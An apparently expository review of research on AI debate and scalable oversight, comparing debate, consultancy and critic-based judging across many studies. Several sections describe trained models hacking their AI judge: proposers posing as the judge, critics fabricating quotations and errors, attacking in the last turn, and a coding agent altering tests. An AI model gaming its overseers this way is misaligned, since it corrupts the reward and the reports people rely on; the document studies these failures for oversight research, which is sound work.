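| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
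| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The results for the two judges of middling strength are the most informative, since Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5's gain on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). Even on the hidden-article tasks, every judge did better when it was given the article than when it was given a debate about it.

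Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did choosing the best of four versions of each argument. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy slightly, mainly when the article was hidden from the judge, but this trend was much weaker than the one Khan and colleagues had found with stories. When judges had to reason step by step before deciding, their accuracy fell or stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may displace better reasoning from the debaters.

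Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its own answer. Better debaters would not have prevented many of these mistakes. Kenton and colleagues thought that training models to judge debates might help, because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

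### When the debater picks a side

Kenton and colleagues also introduced open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen itself and an opponent defends the other answer. To compare it with open consultancy, they reused their existing debates and identified which debater was already defending the answer the model would have chosen.

Judges were about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy when nothing was hidden from them, but more accurate with open consultancy when the article was hidden. They mostly agreed with a lone consultant, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent was present, they rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones. This difference matters for training, but overall accuracy doesn't show it.

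In an invented example, an adviser is right on 80 questions out of 100. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones. In open debate, the judge accepts 66 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones. The judge is right 76 times in both cases, but a developer using the verdicts as rewards would reward 16 wrong answers under consultancy and 10 under debate. Debate could therefore give a better training signal even if it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

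### An answer and a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, goes further and lets both sides choose their positions. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with the solution and gives its reasons. The two then respond to each other in further rounds. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the whole exchange, and decides whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, with the proposer as the adviser.

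The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. A program can check the answers to both. The judge always came from the same company as the debaters, but solved fewer of the problems on its own than they did.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater, judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
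| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The gains are in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". For each verdict,

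F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of those verdicts that are right and *R* is the share of cases deserving that verdict that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Someone who approved every solution by Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because the F1 for "incorrect" would be zero.

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairings but not the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic had given them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail. However, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on how the judge's instructions were worded, and it fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

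### Two conditions for a benefit

The paper proposes that debate helps when two conditions hold:

1. The critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone.
2. The judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The models in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but only three pairings benefited from a critic, so this advantage is not enough on its own. In those three, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own. In the other two, the critic was almost exactly as good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so it had nothing to add.

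To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded how often it worked through the problem for itself. The three judges that benefited did so in at least 88% of cases after full consultancy and at least 91% after full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to treat what the critic said as evidence and report it.

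These conditions are only a hypothesis because there were just five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show whether either would be enough by itself.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June, cast some doubt on the second condition. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (roughly, how often it reached the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong, even though this judge had appeared to check nearly everything. The comparison is not entirely fair, since critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems. The judge also did some checking of its own, because one that only copied the critic would have scored zero whenever the critic was wrong. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges accepting what a better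 classifier told them.

### One critique is nearly enough

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings that benefited, 94 to 99% of verdicts were the same whether the judge saw the full debate or only the solution and that statement. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come just from giving the judge more text.

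This fits the finding by Kenton and colleagues that one round worked as well as three. Later rounds could still be useful. The original proposal needs them to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, but an input that breaks a program is already small enough to check. Debaters trained to win might also use later rounds better, but neither study tested this.

The June update added about 740 competition mathematics problems, and these results are less favourable to debate than they first appear.

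| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate has a higher macro-F1 than consultancy in every row. But judges did worse in consultancy, where the proposer explains its solution, than when they saw the solution alone, apparently because the proposer persuaded them to agree. On mathematics, full debate scored about five points higher than the solution alone with the larger Qwen pairing and five points lower with the smaller one. It made no difference with gpt-oss, so its gain over consultancy there only reversed the harm consultancy had done. On the code and puzzles, the three pairings that benefited from debate also scored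 15 to 19 points higher than with the solution alone.

### Two objections

A commenter on the post who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. The measure gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts evenly, and judges approve more solutions after consultancy. For example, if half of all solutions are correct, a judge who approves solutions at random is right half the time however many it approves, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it approves half of them and about 0.40 if it approves 90%.

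Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect could explain only about one point of the 14-point gain on code. They also used Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses:

J = share of correct solutions approved + share of incorrect solutions rejected − 1

Debate's lead over consultancy was still statistically significant in five of the eight comparisons. The reply shows that the gains are real, but some are much smaller when measured by plain accuracy. The two puzzle pairings gained about 11 percentage points, and the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.6 on code. On mathematics, the same Qwen pairing gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy.

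The commenter's second objection was that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not really an adversary, which makes the method "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that the method was not adversarial. They plan to train models with rewards that set the two sides against each other when they disagree and penalise both when they agree on a wrong answer.

The second objection is more serious. The original proposal also lets debaters agree, so the critic's freedom to do so is not itself a problem. But the critics in this study were trying to be accurate, and nobody had told them to mislead the judge. The results are good evidence that an honest critic can help a weaker judge, much as CriticGPT helped people reviewing code, but they do not show how the judge would cope with a critic that wins by raising false objections.

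### Advisers who can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, deliberately removed the contest. Their method starts with two advisers who have given different answers:

1. Each adviser reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the specific premise or step on which they disagree.
2. Each reconsiders how likely its answer is to be right, then keeps it or adopts the other one, and writes a new argument.
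3. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
4. The judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

For instance, if two advisers disagree about how much heat a chemical reaction releases, the crux might be whether the reaction breaks three bonds or four. In the comparison debates, each adviser had to defend its first answer to the end.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was initially right. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker.

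| What decided the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Debate did very badly here. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, judges chose the right answer after only 33 to 44% of debates. Guessing at random would have scored 50%, because one of the two answers was always right.

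Disagreement resolution did better, but mostly because the advisers settled the answer instead of the judge. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, then accepted 605 of the 607 answers they had agreed on. This is close to OpenTrust, the hypothetical protocol in which the judge accepts everything it is told. Always following the stronger adviser would have done slightly better, but the judge would have needed a way to identify that adviser.

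Jiang and colleagues also added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone on each set of questions. With the weakest judge, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points. With the two stronger judges, debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points. One possible explanation is that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments that only confuse a weak judge. The comparison used only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, and with 367 questions, differences of about three points could easily be chance.

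The method assumes that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues argue that a dishonest adviser would threaten debate just as much. That seems wrong, because a debater has a reason to expose a lie, whereas an adviser who can be persuaded may withdraw the only objection before the judge decides. GPT-4o often switched from the right answer to the wrong one even when no one was trying to deceive it, and these switches made up 36% of its recorded moves.

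### How far can the gap widen?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. They ran three-round debates with 13 models, using 20 questions from each of four sets, and gave every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the same Elo system as Khan and colleagues. The judge wins if it picks the right answer, and otherwise the debaters win. They then compared these ratings with a measure of each model's general ability, its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

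More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions. Their ratings as debaters hardly changed with capability, probably because a more persuasive liar also faced a more persuasive honest opponent. This is encouraging because it suggests that a judge of fixed ability would not do worse as both debaters improved. It also means the predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on the judge's capability.

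When the debaters are 400 points above the judge, the predicted success rate is 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. Success rates generally fell as the gap widened, and the rate for debate levelled off near 50%.

The prediction also allows for chains of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees another. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 70% of the time would both succeed only 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues varied the number of steps, and the 51.7% is the best result they got.

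It is still a rough estimate. The tested models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. The prediction assumes that judging skill keeps rising linearly with general ability, that the steps in a chain are independent, and that the debaters oppose each other, though more advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The rating system does not account for the two conditions proposed in 2026, and two judges with the same general rating could differ greatly in whether they check a critic's claims.

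### Why the results conflict

Debate has helped AI judges most consistently when it gave them information they lacked. Khan and colleagues found a large gain for an AI judge answering questions about a story it could not see. Kenton and colleagues point out that in that study, quotations alone helped even more than quotations with arguments. Much of the gain therefore came from finding the right passage, which does little for a judge that can already see the whole text.

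When nothing is hidden from the judge, it matters more whether the judge can check an objection than whether it could solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles alone, but reached a macro-F1 of 0.906 with a critic because it could check a claimed inconsistency against the grid. The judges in the disagreement-resolution study did about as well alone on expert questions, answering 11 to 26% correctly, but debate left them no better than a coin toss. A dispute about graduate-level chemistry may depend on facts the judge does not know. The comparison is imperfect because those debaters also had to defend fixed answers, and the questions had divided strong models. Errors in research can also be hard to check. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate gave little or no benefit in spotting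 sabotaged research, and that splitting up the inspection gave a small, statistically uncertain gain.

The difference in how many problems the debater and judge can solve is a poor predictor of whether debate helps. On code, the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than its judge, and debate helped that judge. gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, but debate didn't help. The gap in recognising wrong answers explains these results better. It also explains why Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from debates between copies of itself when nothing was hidden from the judge. At the other extreme, Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B seem to have been too weak as judges to use good arguments. Gemma-3-4B also did much worse after debates in the study by Carro and colleagues. Debate seems to help judges between these extremes, though where the extremes lie probably varies by task.

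Some of the conflict comes from differences in the baselines. Kenton and colleagues put the most weight on comparing debate with direct answering, while Elasky and colleagues mainly compared it with consultancy. On the mathematics problems, debate looks consistently better than consultancy, but compared with the solution alone it has one gain, one tie and one loss, much like the mixed results from 2024.

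*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that developers measure in advance whether a critic spots errors better than the judge does. But this requires questions with known answers. For open-ended work, a developer would have to assume that a critic that is better at finding bugs is also better at finding flaws in a research plan, and that the judge can check those flaws as well as it can check bugs.

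## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

The 2018 proposal was a training method, but none of the experiments described so far trained models to debate. Training should bring debaters closer to the optimal play that the argument for honesty depends on, but it may also teach them how to fool the judge. Only experiments that train debaters can show which effect is stronger, so they are the most important test of the proposal.

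Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind intend to use debate only to make the training reward more accurate. Once the model is in use, they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic and any later turns. The accuracy of the proposer's answers therefore matters more than the accuracy of the judge, and a critic that sometimes lies may be acceptable if its attacks lead the proposer to give better answers. The team's main worry is that rewarding mistakes could have wider effects. For example, a coding agent rewarded for altering the tests it was supposed to pass may learn that the ends justify the means.

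### Early attempts

Two early experiments used questions about a story the judge could not see. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they could measure judge accuracy but not whether the model's own answers improved.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan trained debaters and a judge at the same time, all built on Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge learned from the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But the trained judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters, so the gain probably came from training it.

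In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo already trained to imitate human verdicts. The debater was a Llama model with eight billion parameters. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one to see which left the judge more confident in the debater's side. They then trained the model to favour that speech.

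Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although the debaters were not rewarded for accuracy. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a lone consultant in a similar way, it became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

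Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Most of the benefit seems to have come from showing the judge the evidence for both sides. The study also tested only an information gap, because the small debater had read the story but was otherwise less capable than its judge.

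### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a much more demanding test, with no hidden text and no assigned answers. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic comments on the solution, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The proposer and critic are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. Both can reason privately at any length before writing what the judge sees.

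The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays unchanged throughout. It solves 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The proposer starts slightly below that level but soon exceeds it.

The judge considers each solution eight separate times, and the proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour:

proposer's reward = *r*

critic's reward = 1 − *r*

If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic loses some of its reward if it exceeds a word limit. Roughly half of each training batch trains the model as a proposer, and the other half trains it as a critic.

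The team trained the same starting model in two other ways for comparison. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge sees the proposer's solution without a critique. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with an answer key. RLVR gives a rough ceiling on performance because the model can't earn reward by fooling a judge. The other two methods use the answer key only to measure results.

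| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| RLVR, with the answer key | 77.30% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between AI feedback and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

On 1,000 problems, training with the answer key would give about 47 more correct answers than training with AI feedback alone, and debate would give about 21 more. The 45% is rough because both gaps are small. The lower end of the 95% interval for debate's accuracy is 73.69%, which would cut the share recovered to 23%. The team ran RLAIF three times, debate four times and RLVR only once. They also acknowledge that they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

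These peaks are the highest accuracy each run reached, and a developer without an answer key could not tell when they occurred, so accuracy after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

### How the judge went wrong without a critic

Kenton and colleagues defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. Write *TP* for correct answers that the judge approves, *FN* for correct answers it rejects, *FP* for wrong answers it approves and *TN* for wrong answers it rejects. Then

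MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The invented figures below illustrate hacking in 100 answers.

| | Early in training | After the proposer learns to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 65 |
| Correct answers approved | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 30 |
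| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.52 | 0.26 |

A developer who could see only the reward would think that training was going very well.

In the real runs without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments that looked like they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

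A trick like this spreads easily because it works on any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some. When the team cut the number of training problems by four fifths, the models started hacking sooner. Models trained with the answer key did much better on problems they had practised than on new ones. With an AI judge, the rewards on the two sets were much closer, so fooling the judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

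With a critic in training, the proposer did not learn to pose as the judge, though it still took shortcuts. The critic often pointed out missing steps. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely swayed a majority of the judge's verdicts. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer than it had without a critic. The team does not know exactly why it did, or why accuracy then stopped short of the RLVR ceiling.

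One of the fears from 2018 was that self-play might go in circles. To test this, they matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points, but there was no clear cycling.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps, so that the judge could check each one, led to a lower peak and then a rapid decline. The team suspects that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The result shows that dividing an argument into small pieces doesn't by itself make it harder to fool the person or model checking it, but it isn't a test of decomposition, because one judge still read the whole solution.

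### Rewards override instructions

To test whether debate could cope with a model that started out dishonest, Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to give wrong final answers. At first the proposers obeyed, making unexplained leaps and sometimes mentioning that they were supposed to be wrong. Later they ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, because correct answers won more often. Their peak accuracy was close to that of proposers with normal instructions, and debate again kept the judge more reliable than RLAIF did.

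In one version, the critic also had instructions to mislead, and the judge was weakened. Accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

As the team says, this is a mild test. A model that ignores a dishonest instruction to earn more reward may not give up a dishonest habit learned in earlier training, particularly one that was always rewarded. Rewards can also override good instructions. Most of the critics began with instructions to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded anything and behaved just like critics instructed to attack. A developer therefore can't rely on telling a critic to be honest if training rewards it for objecting.

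### An extra round for a weaker judge

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made hacking start sooner. They compared three versions of the game: one without a critic, one with a critique, and one in which the proposer could also reply to the critique. Each added turn kept the judge more reliable and the proposer more accurate. When the proposer could reply, training with the weakened judge made it nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

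The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge in preliminary runs, perhaps because the critique had already kept that judge reliable. Elasky and colleagues had found that extra rounds barely changed verdicts with untrained debaters, but they left open whether those rounds would help in training. Extra rounds do seem to help in training when the judge is weak enough.

The arguments were unimpressive. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations or falsely said that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer replied with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply. This may be because the reply exposed some of the critic's false claims, but the study does not establish this.

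### Why the critic needed a word limit

All these results depend on limiting the critique to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was treating long critiques as strong ones. Kenton and colleagues now think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

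The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. The team sees some value in this, because a solution that survives is probably a good one. They compare the critic to a lawyer whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of the truth. But the word limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. It leaves enough room to explain a slip in algebra, but a flaw in the design of a long experiment might take a page.

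A further experiment suggests that the critic can tell whether a solution is correct more easily than it can explain this to the judge. The team froze the proposer and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for saying whether solutions were correct, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either problem would limit how much a better critic could help.

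The study also scores only the final answer, so a proposer can get full marks for faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. This makes judging harder too, because if the critic finds a mistake in the working, the judge still has to decide whether the answer is right, which may mean solving the problem without help. In the original proposal, by contrast, exposing one false claim decides the debate. Debate might work better on tasks that reward sound reasoning, but most of those tasks have no answer key for checking this.

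### Better answers from a misled judge

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way and got a more troubling result. Their proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The debates were about problems from a well-known set of competition mathematics questions. In one version, the critic spoke once after the proposal, and in another, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

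Both versions improved the proposer's accuracy more than training it alone against the same judge, but less than training with the answer key. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call the solution correct at first, then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

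The proposer could keep improving even though the judge was often wrong, because a reward can be useful as long as correct solutions receive more of it than wrong ones on average. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge approving only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, the judge approves 24 of those and rejects 18 of the 20 wrong ones, so it is right only 42 times. A correct solution still receives three times the average reward of a wrong one. The reward would stop being useful if the critic got every solution rejected, because all solutions would then receive the same reward.

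Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, lost nothing by lying, and had the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a false objection, or having both sides write closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or whether the critic would find subtler tricks.

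The results come from one run of each method on one set of problems. The team also put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer working alone. With a copy of Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, because that judge could already recognise nearly all the correct solutions. The critic still became more misleading, though more slowly.

### Why the two results differ

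| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly within its abilities |
| Private reasoning | Any length | At most 768 tokens, or about 550 words |
| Critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or proposer in the longer version | Critic |
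| Accuracy of verdicts in training | Mostly steady | Fell sharply in the longer version |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to the problems used. They think the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its private reasoning. If the proposer has little left to learn, the critic may have few real errors to find, and so more reason to invent them.

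The word limit is probably more important, because the DeepMind critic also took over when it had no limit. The judge's strength also seems to matter, since the DeepMind critic bluffed far more against the weakened judge. Speaking last made the late change of position possible in the longer version of the Qwen game, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. The two teams disagree less than their headline results suggest, since both found that a critic with enough freedom learns to mislead the judge, and one found a crude way to stop most of it.

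### Does the critic have to be trained?

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-N selection as a substitute for full training, which is expensive. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. With replies, that is more than 52,000 texts per question and costs about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged each exchange.

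From these verdicts, the team could calculate what would happen if the proposer or critic always picked its most successful attempt out of *n*. If a solution has rank *k* in a pool of *N*, where rank *N* is the best, then

chance of selection = (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 and *n* = 10, the highest-scoring solution has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of being selected. The calculation starts with the critic, scoring each solution against the critiques that lower its score most, and then selects the solutions that still score highest. The team could therefore vary the selection pressure on each player separately without generating new solutions or critiques.

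The experiments used 28 questions, drawn from programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer reason at greater length worked better than debate.

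Making the critic pick its most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy, so one ordinary critic seemed to be enough, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect. Results also varied by question. In five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was more likely to produce an input that made the program fail.

In one of these successes, the critic convinced the judge with a wrong calculation. The program was supposed to calculate how many moves a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and its formula was wrong. After a weaker critique that found no failure in small cases, the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The estimate fell to zero after a stronger critique, in which the critic claimed that the right figure for a centre with two neighbouring points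 was 4, while the formula gave 6. The right figure is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first point, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the program, but a similar miscalculation could have convinced the judge just as easily to reject a correct one.

Gould and colleagues' result seems to conflict with DeepMind's. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic was no better than no critic, and they concluded that the proposer and critic must train together. The most likely explanation is that best-of-N can only choose among solutions the model already writes, whereas a proposer that trains on thousands of problems can learn new behavior. It can learn a trick that works on all of them, such as posing as the judge, or learn what a particular frozen critic tends to miss. A critic that is also learning can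 adapt to both. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture tricks that carry over between questions, and they plan to compare it with full training.

DeepMind gives few details of its runs with a frozen critic, and Wells and colleagues didn't include such a run, so it is still unclear whether the critic needs training. This matters because a critic that was never trained to win would require less compute and probably be more honest.

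### Checking the critic's complaints

Another remedy is to reward the critic only for complaints that turn out to be true. *RLAC* (2025) trains a model and its critic together. The critic must name a specific requirement that the output is likely to fail, and an outside validator checks whether the output fails it. This works only when a validator, such as a program that runs a test, can check the complaint reliably.

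Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied a similar idea to mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. Experts scored proofs as 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they were fundamentally wrong. A model called the verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier's basic reward is

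1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if the error it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the verifier's complaints were real and justified its score. They multiplied the original reward by one based on this check, so a correct score with an invented reason could earn nothing. The checking model's average quality rating for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

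The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and 76% of its reward depended on the proof and 24% on the assessment. A wrong proof can earn up to 0.24 if the model honestly marks it as wrong, but earns nothing if the model presents it as complete. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. This is similar to what Irving and colleagues wanted in debate, where debaters would admit ignorance but couldn't win by doing so.

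As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the checking model review every complaint. If enough of the harshest complaints held up, the proof received the low score, and if no complaint held up, it received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the experts completely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with expert opinion. With a lot of extra computing time, the finished model wrote proofs that experts marked as solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scoring 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

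This system is only partly like debate. The verifier got no reward for defeating the proof writer, and the final reward did not come from a weaker judge. The system also started with expert scores, which nobody could supply for work that the experts don't understand. But it does test the idea, shared by debate and decomposition, that confirming an error is easier than finding it. It also directly addresses the false objections that were a problem for both Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues. A debate designer could borrow the method by checking the critic's specific claims separately before the judge gives a verdict.

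### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Most debate theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, published in November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study debaters that have to work this out from the verdicts. In each round, the proposer answers a new question, the two sides argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody reveals the correct answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers the proposer gives before it learns.

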